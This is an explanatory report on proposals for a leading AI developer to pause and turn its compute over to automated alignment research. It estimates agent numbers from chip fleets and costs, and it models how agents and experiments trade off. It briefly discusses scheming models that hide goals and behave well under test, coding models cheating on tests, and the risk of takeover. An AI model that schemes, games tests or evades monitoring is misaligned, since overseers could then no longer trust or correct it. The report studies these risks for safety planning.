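# Using a paused AI developer's compute for automated alignment research

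## What the plan proposes and where it came from

Alignment research is work on making AI systems reliably act as their developers and users intend. Several researchers propose that AI systems should do most of this work, and that a leading developer should pause to allow it. During the pause, the developer would stop training more capable models but keep its existing ones. Most of the chips that run its best model would go to AI agents. These would be thousands of copies of the model, or millions on some estimates, that propose alignment experiments, write and run the code, and report the results with little human help. The researchers hope that some months of this would teach the developer enough to train the next model safely.

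"Alignment" here refers only to a system's motives, not its knowledge or morals, as Transformer's *Can we ever trust AI to watch over itself?* explains. An aligned AI may lack the ability to do what its user wants, and it may faithfully serve a scammer. In a typical research project, researchers might train a small model to conceal a goal and then test which methods expose it, or measure how often a coding model cheats on its tests and whether a change in training stops the cheating. The most troubling case is scheming, in which a model covertly and strategically pursues a hidden objective. A scheming model would behave well whenever it suspected a test, so good behaviour in tests would be weak evidence that it was aligned.

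A developer uses its chips in three ways: to train its next flagship model, which can occupy a large cluster for months; to train and test other models for research (experiment compute); and to run finished models for customers and for its own staff and agents (inference compute). A pause frees some of each. The training cluster can run copies of the existing model instead. Chips used for experiments toward a stronger model can be used for alignment experiments, and agents that were writing code for the successor can move to alignment research. Only the chips that serve customers stay in use by default, since a pause in training does not require the developer to stop selling.

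A paused developer's training cluster alone could run many copies of its model. *Some thoughts on automating alignment research*, an essay by a staff member of the funder Open Philanthropy, considers a model trained for a year on a quarter of the AI chips that existed worldwide in early 2023. Copies of that model running on the same chips could generate about 20 million tokens (word fragments) a second.

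### How the idea developed

Jan Leike, then on OpenAI's alignment team, set out the basic idea in March 2022 in *Alignment MVP*, a post on his blog *Musings on the Alignment Problem*. MVP stands for minimal viable product, a business term for the simplest version of a product that is still useful. Leike proposed building an AI just aligned enough and just capable enough to speed up the alignment of its more capable successors. It would not have to be smarter than the best human experts, because it could work faster than they do and try many things in parallel. It also would not need access to the open internet, or have to share everything it knew, as long as some of what it offered was helpful. Leike wrote that the field had more promising projects at the time than people to pursue them. An automated researcher would let an organisation turn compute, and therefore money, into alignment progress.

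Much of this depends on Leike's premise that evaluating an idea is often easier than having it. If so, a person who could never have produced the best of a million machine-made proposals might still recognise it. Leike also argued that if people cannot recognise a good proposal even with AI assistance, they will fail to adopt other people's good proposals for the same reason.

The main danger, which Leike himself named, is that an AI doing alignment research might speed up the building of stronger models more than it speeds up alignment. Empirical alignment research is much like ordinary machine-learning research, so an AI that could do one could probably do the other. Leike thought machine-learning research was heading for automation anyway. A pause is one answer to the danger, because the developer decides not to use its agents' labour to build a stronger model, but Leike's post did not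 propose a pause.

OpenAI adopted the aim in July 2023, when it formed a team called Superalignment under Leike and Ilya Sutskever and committed 20% of its compute to the effort. AXRP's episode *24 - Superalignment with Jan Leike* (2023) describes the team's goal as solving alignment for superintelligence, meaning AI far beyond human ability, within four years. The team would first build a trustworthy, roughly human-level AI that could do alignment research, then use it to solve the rest of the problem. Leike argued that nobody knew how to align a system vastly smarter than people, but that aligning the next generation of models was substantially easier and perhaps the only part people needed to solve themselves.

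*Some thoughts on automating alignment research* joined this labour to a pause. The essay imagines a cautious group of developers with a lead of some months, meaning the time competitors would need to reach the group's current level. The group keeps pace with its rivals until further progress would carry a significant risk of AI takeover, then stops advancing and turns all its effort to alignment. On the essay's assumptions, each month of lead provides the equivalent of 15,000 human researchers working for 15 months. The author admits to more or less making up the key conversion rate, the amount of AI text that replaces a second of a researcher's time, so the figure shows little beyond how large a gain the author hopes for. The obstacles the essay lists are more solid. Human supervisors may be too few or too slow to keep up with the agents. A thief who copied the model would wipe out the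 whole lead at once, and a developer may not be able to afford for long an expensive model that it does not sell.

Joe Carlsmith, who now works at Anthropic, gave the fullest argument for the approach in *Can we safely automate alignment research* (2025). He starts from the case in which AIs do capabilities research very quickly while safety research still depends on people. In that case, people run out of time unless the safety problem needs very little work. In a talk the same year, *Video and transcript of talk on automating alignment*, he explained that "humans are slow, and there aren't that many of them."

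Carlsmith's central argument compares two routes to an aligned superintelligence. People could work out everything unaided, or they could first build an "alignment MVP", his term for an AI that safely does every cognitive task in alignment research at least as well as top human experts. Building the MVP is no harder than building an aligned superintelligence, so if people could build the superintelligence alone, they could also build the MVP and then finish the job with its help. The MVP route may also work where the unaided route fails. This is a good argument for preferring the MVP route, but it does not establish that either route works, and Carlsmith grants that both may fail.

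He also weakens Leike's point about judging. People who read a colleague's research usually have some reason to believe that the colleague was trying to do good work. They may have no such assurance about an AI, in which case they have to scrutinize the research itself more closely. Carlsmith also sees a serious possibility that a developer gets its MVP and then fails for lack of time, staff or compute, so he thinks restraint in building stronger models remains extremely important even when AIs do the alignment work.

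Automated alignment research is usually proposed without a pause. *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think* (2026), a paper critical of the approach, describes a gradual process in which agents build safety cases (evidence-based arguments that a system is safe) for each new generation of AI and take on more of the research as they improve. People hand over the main responsibility once the agents outperform them at every relevant task.

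### The Plan C roadmap

The most developed current version for a single company is a roadmap by Ryan Greenblatt, of the safety organisation Redwood Research, and Thomas Larsen. It accompanies *AI 2040*, a 2026 scenario from AI Futures Project, the group that also wrote *AI 2027*. The scenario's main story, Plan A, is a recommendation, not a forecast. Rodriguez and Cox, in *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending*, write that in Plan A the United States and China strike a verified deal, and superintelligence arrives in 2040 after a cautious decade of work on alignment. Plan C is for a less fortunate world in which a company must rely largely on its own lead. Greenblatt and Larsen describe their roadmap as a very rough draft, closer to internal research notes than to a finished product.

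The plan assumes that the leading company is responsible enough to make large sacrifices to prevent AI takeover, such as slowing down for several months. But the company would still lean towards going ahead by default, and would run a large risk of takeover to improve its chances of winning. The plan also assumes that competitors, American or foreign, would overtake the leader within 1 to 12 months if it paused.

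There is reason to doubt that the leader would act responsibly. *Why would AI companies use human-level AI to do alignment* points out that AI companies already have human-level researchers, their employees, and that most of them work on making models more capable while a small percentage work on alignment. If it made sense to put most human-level AIs on alignment, it would presumably make sense to put most of the staff there today. A company that has paused answers part of this objection, since it has given up the largest competing use of its agents. But the staffing record is just as relevant to whether a company would pause in the first place.

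Greenblatt and Larsen divide events into four phases. The first, preparation, has already begun and lasts until AI labour speeds up AI research more than threefold, or until AIs can do nearly the whole job of a reasonably senior research engineer as it stood in early 2025. Until then, models are too weak to be a major danger in themselves or to transform safety research. In the second phase, mitigation and elicitation, scheming becomes a serious concern at about the same time as the models become very useful, so the company has to guard against them while learning to get good safety work out of them. The third phase, the pause, uses up most of the company's lead over competitors. Some of the lead must remain for the last phase, which begins at handoff, when AIs take over nearly all research and strategic decisions from humans, because the AIs will need that margin to proceed carefully.

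By default, the pause begins when models reach a level that the roadmap calls Min-H, short for minimum handoff. A Min-H model has enough general ability for handoff to work if it were also aligned and the developer had made some narrow improvements to its skills. At the least, it could automate both AI research and continuing technical safety work. The definition covers only ability, so a scheming model could meet it. The pause gives the developer time to turn a Min-H model into one it can trust with this work.

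Greenblatt and Larsen warn that takeover by misaligned AI is arguably the most likely outcome of the plan. With so little time, the company will sometimes have to go ahead despite substantial risk, and without much confidence about how large that risk is. They offer the plan as advice on how to use limited resources, and they expect companies to do something much less reasonable in practice.

*Plans A, B, C, and D for misalignment risk* (Greenblatt, 2025) had earlier ranked such plans by the political will they require. Plan A needs strong international cooperation and allows ten years for safety work. In Plan B, the US government secures one to three years. Plan C gives a leading company 2 to 9 months, which falls within the roadmap's range of 1 to 12 months. In Plan D, a small team within a company works with limited compute and minimal company support, and Plan E involves almost no dedicated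 effort. Greenblatt estimates takeover risk at 7% under Plan A, rising to 75% under Plan E. He nevertheless concludes that most effort should go into advancing Plans C and D.

The choice between the two ranges for Plan C matters more at the bottom than at the top, where both allow less than a year of pausing. A company with a one-month lead would pause for a few weeks, because it must hold back some of the lead for the period after handoff. Carlsmith, in a later essay on restraint in AI development, calls this kind of pause "burning a lead" and sees a further weakness, because if every company races to gain a lead it can burn, nobody may have much of one. He thinks a world with ideal coordination would hold superintelligence back for years. A company could also buy more time by letting its rivals overtake it, putting all its resources into safety and offering them the results, but Greenblatt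 and Larsen think it quite unlikely that chief executives would allow this.

### When to pause

A company can use its lead only once, and Greenblatt and Larsen argue for using it late. The more capable the models are when the pause begins, the more safety work the company can do each month, and the more closely the models it studies resemble the dangerous ones to come. Handoff requires Min-H models in any case. The company should therefore save its lead until it reaches Min-H, provided the danger on the way there is fairly low compared with the danger beyond it. The argument depends heavily on this condition, which is largely implicit in the roadmap.

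AIs will probably speed up safety research less than other AI research, because safety work is more confused and harder to verify. One estimate in the roadmap accounts for this by raising the general speedup to the power 0.6. When AI labour makes AI research 3 times as fast, safety research goes about 1.9 times as fast, and when AI research goes 15 times as fast, safety research goes about 5 times as fast. A month of pausing at the later point would therefore yield as much safety research as a little over two and a half months at the earlier one. Larsen guesses, but is very uncertain, that Min-H models would speed up AI research by between 5 and 100 times. Under the same rule, safety research would go between 2.6 and 16 times as fast, so a six-month pause would yield between sixteen months and eight years of safety research at the ordinary pace. Greenblatt expects safety research to lag somewhat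 further behind as models improve, so the upper figure is probably too high.

*Intelligence Is Not the Bottleneck*, a position paper for the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning, disputes the premise behind such calculations that the pace of alignment research depends on how capable the AIs are. Some forecasters have inferred from this premise that most alignment work will happen in a critical period of 6 to 12 months. The paper argues that the obstacles are structural barriers that more intelligence does not remove. If that is right, a company that waits takes on extra danger for little benefit.

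The case for pausing early rests on that danger. Less capable models are easier to align, and they can do less harm if the attempt fails. In *Some thoughts on automating alignment research*, developers therefore pause when the next step looks too dangerous, regardless of how useful their models are by then. Greenblatt and Larsen consider this kind of trigger but reject it as the default, because they would rather take some risk early on to have more time at Min-H. Carlsmith mentions another reason to pause early. AI may put biological weapons within reach of more people while defences lag behind, in which case a later pause would have greater downsides.

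Greenblatt and Larsen allow exceptions to pausing at Min-H. A company with an unusually large lead can pause earlier and still have enough time at Min-H. If rivals advance mainly by stealing the leader's models and methods, the leader gives up almost none of its lead by slowing down early, because the rivals slow down too. A company might also push past Min-H if it were confident that it had a method to prevent scheming at higher capability levels, or if more capable models would get the research done faster. Greenblatt and Larsen doubt that they would. They expect human understanding to limit the pace beyond Min-H, because the company would have to hold its AIs back until people understood the work well enough to know that it was correct.

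The choice of trigger would matter much less if models became very useful for alignment well before they became dangerous. Nobody knows whether they will, as the essay that first tied the pause to risk concedes. Carlsmith doubts in any case that a single pause is the right plan. He prefers restraint that applies again at each new level of capability, with standards a developer must meet before moving to the next. That seems wiser if a developer has years, but one with a six-month lead that stopped at each of several levels would have only weeks for each.

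## Converting compute into researcher-equivalents

A developer can calculate from its chip count how much text its models could produce in a day. Converting that output into a number of researchers requires an exchange rate between machine text and human work. The unit is the researcher-equivalent, the amount of AI work that matches one human researcher's working day on tasks the AI can do. The exchange rate in the early essay that linked automated research to a pause was more or less made up. Later estimates rest on some measurement, but they still differ by a factor of ten or more, and much of the difference comes from the exchange rate.

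### From chips to workers

In October 2025 Epoch AI, a research institute that collects data on AI, estimated how many "digital workers" OpenAI could run on tasks that AI could already do. Because some chips do far more work than others, it measured computing capacity in H100-equivalents, each equal to one Nvidia H100, a widely used AI chip. From press reports, it estimated that OpenAI had access to about 1.1 million H100-equivalents and used 44% of them, or about 480,000, for inference (running finished models).

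At their rated speed, 480,000 H100s would do about 8 × 10²⁵ operations a day. Chips that run language models are much slower than this in practice. Epoch AI assumed that OpenAI achieved between 5% and 30% of the rated speed, which gives around 10²⁵ operations a day. To generate a token, a model does roughly two operations for each active parameter (an internal number that it uses for that token). OpenAI does not publish the size of GPT-5, its best model at the time. If we guess that it has 50 to 300 billion active parameters, each token takes 100 to 600 billion operations, so the chips could generate somewhere between 10 and 100 trillion tokens a day.

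An estimate based on usage gives a similar figure. ChatGPT was probably sending around 4 billion messages a day. Assuming 4,000 tokens a message, that is 16 trillion tokens a day. Software that calls the model through OpenAI's API (its paid programming interface) might add another quarter, for a total of 20 trillion. Epoch AI combined the two approaches into a median of 19 trillion tokens a day. Google's models were processing about 35 trillion a day at roughly the same time, so the estimate is at least plausible. The close match between the two approaches is weak evidence that the figure is right, since one depends on a guessed model size and the other on a guessed message length.

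Epoch AI first converted tokens into workers using the speed of human thought. A person thinking at around 380 words a minute produces about 240,000 tokens in an eight-hour day. Dividing 19 trillion tokens by 240,000 gives about 80 million workers. This assumes that a token of GPT-5's output is worth as much as a token of human thought, which may not be true.

The alternative rate comes from METR, an organisation that measures which software tasks AI systems can complete and how long the same tasks take skilled people. GPT-5 typically spent between 100,000 and 1 million tokens on a task that takes a person an hour. Eight hours of such work would take 0.8 to 8 million tokens, so 19 trillion tokens a day would support 2.4 to 24 million workers. For alignment research, much of which is software work, this rate seems better than the thinking-speed rate because it compares tokens with finished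 tasks rather than with a stream of words that may not produce a result.

Epoch AI gave weight to both and estimated a median of 7 million workers, with a 90% interval from 400,000 to around 300 million, a roughly 750-fold range.

Some earlier estimates divided a developer's computing power by that of a human brain instead of counting tokens. The brain's computing power is highly uncertain, but if it is 10¹⁵ operations a second, then 10²⁵ operations a day would match only about 100,000 brains. Epoch AI calls this around 500 times smaller than its own estimate, although 7 million is only about 70 times 100,000. Part of the gap arises because the brain calculation is based on brains working around the clock, while the token calculation is based on eight-hour days. With eight-hour days, the same chips would match about 350,000 brains, a twentieth of 7 million.

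Epoch AI estimates that all the frontier AI companies together employ on the order of 10,000 people, many of whom are not researchers. Even the bottom of the 90% interval for the number of AI workers is 40 times that. So although the number of AI workers is extremely uncertain, a shortage of them is unlikely to hold a paused developer back, provided that they can do the research.

### Larger fleets and newer chips

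OpenAI's stock of chips has grown a good deal since then. Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) puts it at 1.74 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, with a 90% interval of 1.25 to 2.19 million. Epoch AI derived this estimate from the 1.9 gigawatts of data-centre power that OpenAI had disclosed, assuming that OpenAI's chip purchases followed Nvidia's sales. As a check, Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) starts from the $16.3 billion that OpenAI reportedly spent on cloud computing in 2025 and arrives at 1.64 million. Both figures probably leave out the chips Microsoft uses to serve OpenAI's models to its own customers, which might add another 25%. OpenAI does not control those chips, so it could not use them for alignment research.

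About half of OpenAI's compute in 2025, or some 870,000 H100-equivalents, went to inference. That is 1.8 times the 480,000 in the October estimate. If the number of workers grows in proportion, it rises from 7 million to about 12.7 million. A developer that gave 60% of its inference chips to agents and kept the rest for customers would have about 7.6 million workers. Both figures are scaled up from Epoch AI's estimates, with no change in the size of the model, the share of their rated speed that the chips achieve, or the number of tokens in a day's work. The original uncertainty also applies to them, so the 90% interval for the 7.6 million, scaled in the same way, runs from about 440,000 to 330 million.

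The same rule gives comparable numbers for the other leading developers.

| Developer | H100-equivalents, end of 2025 | 90% interval | Researcher-equivalents, by the same rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | 1.74 million | 1.25–2.19 million | 7.6 million |
| Google DeepMind | 1.58 million | 1.01–2.55 million | 6.9 million |
| Anthropic | 1.19 million | 0.84–1.72 million | 5.2 million |
| Meta Superintelligence Labs | 1.00 million | 0.61–1.64 million | 4.4 million |
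| SpaceXAI | 0.62 million | 0.55–0.70 million | 2.7 million |

The last column is rougher for the other four than for OpenAI, because it assumes that each of them also puts half its compute into inference. Epoch AI notes that most of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to research and training, so Anthropic had fewer inference chips than this assumption implies, and a pause would free more chips. The estimate of Anthropic's fleet size is also less certain than the interval may suggest, because it rests mainly on a leaked memo in which OpenAI estimated Anthropic's capacity. For Google and Meta, it is hard to tell how much of the parent company's compute goes to the AI laboratory.

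A developer paused in 2027 would have much more compute. Some outside forecasters expect OpenAI and Anthropic each to have 5 to 6 gigawatts by the end of 2026, and newer chips do more computation per watt. Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) infers from this that they would have about four times as many H100-equivalents as a year earlier. If everything else stayed the same, OpenAI's 7.6 million researcher-equivalents would become about 30 million.

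An old headcount can't be scaled up by H100-equivalents alone, because other things have changed too, most clearly the chips. H100-equivalents measure a chip's peak rate of 8-bit arithmetic. But an agent that has worked for some hours carries a long record of files, commands and results, which the chips must keep in memory and read for each new token, so memory and the links between chips matter about as much as arithmetic. Li reported in *AI inference capacity grew 4.6× in one year* (November 2026) that the capacity of the world's AI chips to run agents had grown 4.6 times in a year, while their peak arithmetic had grown only 2.6 times. Scaling a headcount by H100-equivalents over that year would have given a figure too low by a factor of nearly 1.8.

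The growth figure comes from a model of the hardware. According to *Совокупная мощность ИИ-чипов выросла за год в 4,6 раза* (2026), an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, the model assumes that each request has 262,000 tokens of stored context and about 1,000 new ones. It predicts that on this workload one GB300, a recent Nvidia chip, has the capacity of eight H200s from the generation before. When Epoch AI tested the prediction on Kimi K3, an openly available AI model, the GB300 reached only about half the predicted throughput.

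NVIDIA reports a far wider gap on a benchmark called AgentPerf, with each GB300 running 57.5 agents at once and each H200 running 1.4. At those rates, and counting a GB300 as 2.5 H100-equivalents, OpenAI's 870,000 H100-equivalents of inference would run about 1.2 million agents if the chips were all H200s and about 20 million if they were all GB300s. NVIDIA has an interest in making its new chips look good, and its 41-fold advantage is hard to reconcile with Epoch AI's eightfold one. On NVIDIA's figures, the mix of chips could change the number of agents by a factor of about 16, which is more than all the adjustments for fleet size above. On Epoch AI's figures, the factor would be only about 3.

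The newest estimate starts from memory supply and doesn't use tokens per working day. *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming* (Li and Bye, 2026) uses the projected supply for 2025 to 2027 of high-bandwidth memory, the component that limits how many AI chips manufacturers can make, to estimate how many GB300-equivalents the industry could build. It then multiplies that number by the number of agents each could run. An agent here is one continuously running session of a model like those behind the coding tools Claude Code and Codex. The total is 33 to 171 million simultaneous agents with frontier models, according to the abstract of the full report in Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI*. Because agents run all 168 hours of the week and a full-time employee works about 40, these agents would supply the hours of 140 to 700 million full-time employees. With a cheaper model, DeepSeek V4 Pro,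 the same hardware could run about 1.9 billion agents.

A single developer would have only a fraction of that worldwide supply. Epoch AI estimates that OpenAI used around 10% to 15% of the AI compute in operation at the end of 2025. If it had the same share of the new hardware, put half into inference and gave agents 60% of that half, it would run roughly 1 to 8 million agents at a time, which would work as many hours as 4 to 32 million full-time employees. This range includes the earlier figures of 7.6 and 30 million, but it is a weaker measure because Li and Bye count the hours agents run, whether or not they produce anything useful, while the rate derived from METR's tests counts tasks the model finished.

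### What the money would buy

Dividing a compute budget by the hourly cost of an agent also gives an estimate of how many agents could run. According to Epoch AI, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, testified that the company would spend $50 billion on compute in 2026. Half of that is about $68 million a day. In recent experiments, research agents have cost between about $4 and $22 an hour each to run. With $68 million a day, about 710,000 agents could run around the clock at $4 an hour, or about 130,000 at $22.

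The two prices cover different things. The higher one comes from an Anthropic alignment project in which agents worked for 800 hours at a cost of about $18,000, according to gentic.news's summary of Anthropic's June 2026 report *When AI builds itself*. That price includes the chips for the agents' small experiments, while the lower price is closer to the cost of running the model alone. The 130,000 agents would therefore be able to run small experiments, whereas the 710,000 could read, reason and write code but would need more chips to train or test anything. Because of this difference, the two counts are not the low and high ends of one estimate.

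Both estimates are probably too low, because they use the prices customers pay rather than the developer's own costs. Anthropic took in $1.70 for every dollar it spent on compute in the third quarter of 2026, according to PYMNTS's *Anthropic Narrows Revenue Gap With OpenAI Ahead of Its IPO*. Much of that compute went to research, which brought in no revenue. If half of it served customers, Anthropic earned about $3.40 for each dollar it spent on compute for them. At that ratio, a price of $4 corresponds to a cost of less than $1.20, and the estimate of 710,000 agents rises to 2.4 million.

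OpenAI's figures for 2025 suggest an even wider margin between list price and cost. If 44% of its cloud spending went to inference, it paid about $20 million a day to generate the 19 trillion daily tokens that Epoch AI estimates, or roughly $1 per million. Its API price for GPT-5 was $10 per million output tokens. The token estimate may be well off, and list price is a poor guide to average revenue when so many people use ChatGPT for free. Still, both companies' figures suggest that list prices are above cost.

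An agent that runs all day also covers three eight-hour shifts, so if an hour of its time is worth an hour of a researcher's, 2.4 million agents do the work of about 7 million people. The fleet calculation, with all of OpenAI's inference chips running agents, gave 12.7 million. The two estimates are closer than one might expect from such crude methods, but some of the agreement must be luck, since the first uses a budget for 2026 and the second uses the fleet as of December 2025.

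The savings apply only to chips the developer already has under contract. Anthropic usually books computing capacity 12 to 18 months ahead, but when demand exceeded supply in the third quarter of 2026, it had to buy another $5 billion worth at short notice. That capacity cost significantly more than its long-term contracts, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic reports $567 million loss*. A developer that wanted to expand its automated workforce for a pause of a few months would face the same expensive short-notice market.

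Falling costs, by contrast, would increase the number of agents a developer could run. Emberson and Roodman, in a September 2026 report that Epoch AI lists, found that the cost of a given level of AI performance had dropped by about 47% a quarter since 2023. At that pace, the same budget would pay for more than three times as many agents at the end of a six-month pause as at the beginning. But a developer that had stopped training stronger models would benefit less, to the extent that the drop comes from newly trained models.

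### Agents already at work

Anthropic reported in September 2026 that about 30,000 agents at a time were working on its most-used internal research platform. Unlike the estimates above, this number is an observation of real use. The company spent almost $10 billion on computing between July and September 2026, or about $40 billion a year, according to a figure in Epoch AI's *Publications*. Half of that annual amount would run about 570,000 agents at $4 an hour each, or 104,000 at $22. The observed number is about a twentieth of the larger figure and a little under a third of the smaller.

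Anthropic was not pausing, so it also needed compute to serve customers and train new models. Running 30,000 agents around the clock at $22 an hour would cost $5.8 billion a year, about 14% of its compute spending, which seems a believable share for one internal platform. Any agents it ran outside that platform would add to the count. The cost-based estimates are therefore not obviously wrong, but planning for 100,000 agents means extrapolating by a factor of three from what a developer has reported, and planning for several million means extrapolating by a factor of more than a hundred.

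The amount of research that existing agents add is harder to estimate. In the second quarter of 2026, Anthropic's contributors merged eight times as much code per day as they had between 2021 and 2024. Coding is only part of a researcher's job, so this does not mean they did eight times the research. Kwa (2026), a researcher at METR, modelled the effect on research as a whole. If the new code is as good and as concise as the old, all of his models imply that coding agents alone have more than doubled a researcher's effective output. Others at METR disagree with him, and his result gives only a lower bound. Still, it suggests that the number of agents, or of lines they write, is a bad guide to the speed of research.

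### Why a headcount overstates research capacity

A digital worker in Epoch AI's sense matches a person only on the tasks that the AI can do. Epoch AI itself says that seven million digital workers could not do the jobs of seven million people, because human jobs include tasks at which the models fail however many tokens they use. The best models still failed at some of these tasks in late 2026. In a test that Epoch AI reported that November, Kelly Hong gave GPT-6.2 Astra, Fable 5.2 and four other models real work from Epoch AI, and none of the six met the standard it expects of an employee.

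The tasks that agents cannot do matter more as the number of agents grows. Suppose agents can do 90% of a research project and people must do the rest at their usual pace. The project can then go at most ten times as fast, however many agents there are, because the human tenth still takes as long as before. If people have to do only 1%, the limit is a hundred times. This is known as Amdahl's law, after a similar limit on how much extra processors can speed up a program. A model that needs human help less often would raise the limit, but going from 100,000 agents to 7 million would not.

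A car company can double its output by doubling its workers and machines and having them repeat the same work, but a research team gains almost nothing from making the same discovery twice. Trammell (2026), in *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, argues that growth models fail to account for this when they let more researchers speed up progress without limit. In his model, the useful amount of research depends on whichever is scarcer, the researchers or the means of dividing up their work and combining the results.

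Copies of one model are especially prone to repetition, because they share their biases. Trammell suggests that Einstein and Bohr together may have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred copies of Einstein would have. In alignment research, if a model is wrong about where to look for a hidden objective, a million copies of it will tend to look in the same wrong places, and their agreement will be very weak evidence that they are right. Teams of AIs are currently much less varied in their thinking than human teams, but Trammell thinks further training might eventually make them more varied, because neural networks are easier to alter than brains.

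Some work also has to happen in order. Trammell gives the example of a robot factory. No number of engineers could double its productivity in ten minutes, because each improvement has to be found, installed and tested before the next round can begin. Training a model is also a series of steps that each depend on the one before. More chips allow more experiments in parallel but do not make any single experiment shorter. If an alignment method takes three weeks to train and test, a developer with a six-month pause can learn from about eight rounds of results, whether it has a thousand agents or a million.

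A developer can use the same chips to run fewer copies of an agent at higher speed. AI 2027's *Compute Forecast* describes a scenario in which a leading company runs about a million copies at 50 times human thinking speed by the end of 2027. Such agents would add little delay between experiments, but the experiments themselves would take just as long. Speed is therefore most valuable for work that consists mainly of reasoning, proof or code, and least valuable where each idea needs a long training run.

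Agents do have advantages that human organisations lack. A new copy starts with everything the model already knows and can take over all of another agent's files and experiment logs, so it doesn't need months of training. Trammell expects this to cause a large one-time increase in the number of researchers who can usefully work together, and he thinks automation will greatly speed up many fields, including AI. He denies only that this number can rise without limit. A million researchers would still have to avoid overlapping plans, learn from one another's results and divide the promising directions sensibly among themselves.

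Hardly anyone has measured how many agents can work on a problem before adding more stops helping. Trammell proposes giving larger and larger groups of agents a well-defined problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and recording how much each group achieves in a fixed time. If the gains ran out at around 100,000 agents, a developer planning a pause would have enough agents even under the most pessimistic estimates, and would do better to use its remaining chips for experiments.

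## Dividing the compute among customers, agents and experiments

A paused developer can use its chips mainly to serve paying customers, run agents, and run the experiments those agents design. These uses compete for the same chips, so a developer that gave every spare chip to agents could run a great many of them but none of their experiments.

Customers help pay for everything else. The developer must pay for the chips it has under contract even if they earn nothing. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) points out that investors finance most of what AI companies spend. A company could therefore probably cut back its service for a few months without running out of cash. But investors put in money because they expect revenue later, and customers who lose access may move to a rival that has not paused.

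Agents supply ideas, code and analysis, but each additional agent adds less once they begin to repeat one another's work. Experiments provide evidence that agents can't get by reasoning alone. For example, a team that wants to know whether a change in training stops a coding model from cheating has to train a model with the change and count how often it cheats. Good reasoning beforehand can make the experiment smaller or show that it isn't worth running.

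Agents that might be misaligned need monitoring, which also takes compute. OpenAI said in August 2026 that its new safety monitoring added about 20% to its compute use (reported in Constantin 2026, *OpenAI’s safety monitoring adds about 20% compute overhead*). AI 2027's compute forecast had assumed an overhead of only 5%, from a monitor that took a tenth as much compute to run as the model it watched and read half of that model's text.

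### The trade-off between agents and experiments

Economists describe trade-offs of this kind with a production function, a formula that gives the output for any combination of inputs. The usual choice here has a constant elasticity of substitution:

Y = [αE^ρ + (1 − α)L^ρ]^(1/ρ), where ρ = (σ − 1)/σ

Y is the amount of research done in a given time, E is the compute used for experiments, and L is the labour of the agents. The weight α, between 0 and 1, sets how much experiments matter relative to labour. The elasticity σ measures how easily one input can replace the other. If σ is below 1, the inputs are complements, and with experiment compute fixed, output has a ceiling that adding agents can't raise. If σ is above 1, they are substitutes, and enough agents can make up for a lack of experiments. When σ is exactly 1, the formula would divide by zero, so economists use its limit, Y = E^α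 × L^(1 − α).

With equal weights (α = 0.5) and E and L both starting at 1, output is also 1. Suppose the number of agents then rises a hundredfold. If σ = 0.5, ρ is −1 and output is 1/(0.5/1 + 0.5/100), or about 2.0. If the new agents also take half of the chips that experiments were using, output is 1/(0.5/0.5 + 0.5/100), or about 1.0, so the developer gets no more research done than before. If σ = 2, ρ is 0.5 and the same two cases give about 30 and 29, so taking chips from experiments hardly reduces output.

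| Elasticity σ | Output with 100 times the agents | The same, with half the experiment compute | Best share of chips for agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 1.0 | 9% |
| 0.83 | 6.0 | 3.6 | 32% |
| 1 | 10 | 7.1 | 50% |
| 2 | 30 | 29 | 99% |

The last column is for a developer with a fixed pool of chips, which could supply 1 unit of experiment compute if they all ran experiments or 100 units of labour if they all ran agents. The best ratio of experiment chips to agent chips is then 100^(1 − σ), so agents should get anywhere from a tenth of the pool to almost all of it, depending on the elasticity σ. When agents and experiments are complements, reducing the compute each agent needs is a reason to give agents a smaller share of the chips, because fewer chips then supply all the labour that the experiments can use.

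### Estimates of the elasticity

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, made the first empirical estimate of σ for AI research. They used data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024, with 27 observations of one company in one year. Over that period compute became much cheaper relative to researchers' wages. If the two inputs are substitutes, a company should respond to a 1% change in their relative price by raising its compute per researcher by more than 1%. The estimating equation is

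ln(E/L) = σ × ln(w/r) + constant

where w is the wage and r the price of compute. It gave σ = 2.58, which makes compute and labour strong substitutes.

Because research on a large model may need large experiments, Whitfill and Wu then tried a second version that replaced raw compute with the number of experiments near the size of the company's biggest training runs. Compute got cheaper, but training runs grew so fast that each of these experiments became more expensive relative to wages. In this version, they estimated σ at −0.10. A negative value is impossible in the model, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra researchers add nothing unless the number of large experiments also grows.

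Neither number is reliable. Whitfill and Wu had no yearly figures for research compute, so they assumed that it was always a third as large as training compute. This assumption keeps the number of large experiments constant, and they admit that the second estimate could be badly wrong as a result. The first estimate fell from 2.58 to 0.89 when they calculated compute prices another way, which changes the result from substitutes to complements.

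Tom Davidson reached an intermediate figure by a different route in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025), a rough note from Forethought, which researches the transition to advanced AI. His best guess is that ρ is between −0.2 and 0, so σ is between about 0.83 and 1. Estimates for other parts of the economy are mostly lower. With equal weights on labour and compute, they imply that unlimited numbers of brilliant researchers using today's compute could speed up AI software progress by a factor of only about 2 to 100, depending on the estimate. Davidson finds a ceiling below 10 implausible and doubts one below 30. He argues that so many researchers could design smaller experiments, stop failing ones early and make all of the software more efficient, which would allow more experiments on the same chips.

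Davidson also argues against the second version of Whitfill and Wu's model. For a decade, the largest training runs grew faster than the world's supply of AI chips, so the number of near-frontier experiments anyone could run fell. If those experiments were the bottleneck, progress in algorithms should have slowed, but he sees no sign that it did. This is a good reason to doubt an elasticity of zero. His own range is still a judgement, since he starts from the ceiling he finds believable and works back to the elasticity. It also extends the formula far beyond its evidence, because the economic studies cover roughly twofold changes in labour relative to capital, whereas a pause could involve changes of a hundredfold or more.

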